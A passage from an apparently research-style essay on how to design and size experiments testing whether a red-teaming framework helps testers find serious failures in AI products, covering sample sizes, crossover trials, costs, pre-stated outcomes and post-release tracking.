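| 1 | 25% | 251 | 502 | 126 |

The formula underestimates how many testers are needed when groups are very small, so eight people would be too few for a trial. Adding a reminder group of the same size would increase the two-group totals by half.

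Existing data suggest that both values of *c* are realistic. The counts from the ten professionals on the university network imply a *c* of about 0.5. The severity scores of Yu and colleagues' unaided testers had a *c* of at least 1.1, because one person scored almost six times the mean. With a *c* of 1.1, detecting a 50 per cent gain would take 76 people per group. A trial that counts findings may therefore need far fewer people than one that adds up severity points, but a count gives trivial and disastrous flaws the same weight. Counting only serious findings is a possible compromise.

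If people work in teams, the formula applies to teams. Twelve people in three teams of four provide three results, not twelve.

Crossover trials have a serious weakness because testers cannot forget a framework after using it. Gray and Salzman explain that someone who uses method A and then method B is not using B alone. Having half of the testers start with each method balances the effects of practice, but those who start with the framework may carry its ideas into their free session, making the two methods look more alike. Researchers could analyse only the first sessions, but a crossover trial of 126 people would then have 63 in each group, enough to detect a 50 per cent gain but not the 25 per cent gain it was designed to detect.

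Pay varies even more than skill. Lin and colleagues paid each tester $2,000, while Yu and colleagues paid about $150. At those rates, paying 126 people for one session each would cost between about $19,000 and $252,000, not counting the work of building targets and judging reports.

### Which results would count against the framework

The researchers should publish one main outcome before the trial, such as the number of distinct, confirmed, serious failures per tester. Gray and Salzman warn against picking out attractive differences after seeing the data. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

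The researchers should also state the smallest gain that would justify the framework's cost. A result that is "not significant" does not by itself count against the framework, because the trial may have been too small to detect that gain. Suppose the smallest worthwhile gain is 25 per cent. With 63 testers per group and a *c* of 1, a trial that found no difference would have a 95 per cent range from about 35 per cent worse to 35 per cent better, so a 25 per cent gain would still be possible. With 251 per group, the range would be about 17 per cent either way, which would rule out a gain of that size.

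| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The whole 95 per cent range is below a 25 per cent gain over free work | The framework does not improve the search enough to justify its cost |
| The framework beats free work, but the range rules out a 25 per cent gain over the reminder | Its list of risks may help, but the remaining steps add too little |
| It finds more of the listed seeded flaws but fewer of the unlisted ones | It creates blind spots, which may outweigh the gain |
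| It raises coverage or success rates but not serious findings | It changes what testers do without finding more of what matters |

The framework could still be useful for other purposes, even if testers who used it found no more failures than those who didn't. A company might want it for comparable records, for example. The researchers would need to measure that benefit too, for instance by asking engineers to reproduce and repair failures from each group's reports without knowing which group wrote them.

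### A cheaper sequence

Few organisations would pay for a trial with hundreds of professionals without some sign that the framework helps. They could start by running the same AI agent many times on each target with the framework, with the reminder and with neither. This pilot would reveal practical problems, such as seeded flaws that every run or no run finds, and counting rules that judges can't apply consistently. The researchers could fix these before recruiting people.

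A crossover trial with about 32 people could come next. If *c* is 1 and the correlation is 0.5, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent gain. It would probably miss a smaller gain, but it would provide two estimates needed to plan a larger trial: how much red teamers differ and how closely each person's two results agree.

The last stage would follow real products after release. Users, outside researchers and incidents eventually reveal some of the failures that a red team missed. The Technology Coalition recommends using misuse discovered after launch to guide later rounds of testing, and records of that misuse could also help compare methods. A company with many products could randomly choose which ones its teams test with the framework, then count the serious failures found in each product over the following year.

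This comparison would be slow and noisy. Popular products attract more attacks, so the company would have to adjust for the number of users, and some failures would come from updates made after the test. But the comparison would include failures that no experimenter thought to plant. Mackay, in *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, expected some readers to mistake Gray and Salzman's criticism for a blind application of laboratory methods to field studies. Field and laboratory results have different weaknesses, so a framework that did well in both would have much stronger support than one that did well in only one.

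Companies could start keeping the necessary records before anyone runs a trial. For each serious failure that appears after release, they would note whether the tested version already had it, whether it was within the red team's scope, and which procedure the team had followed.
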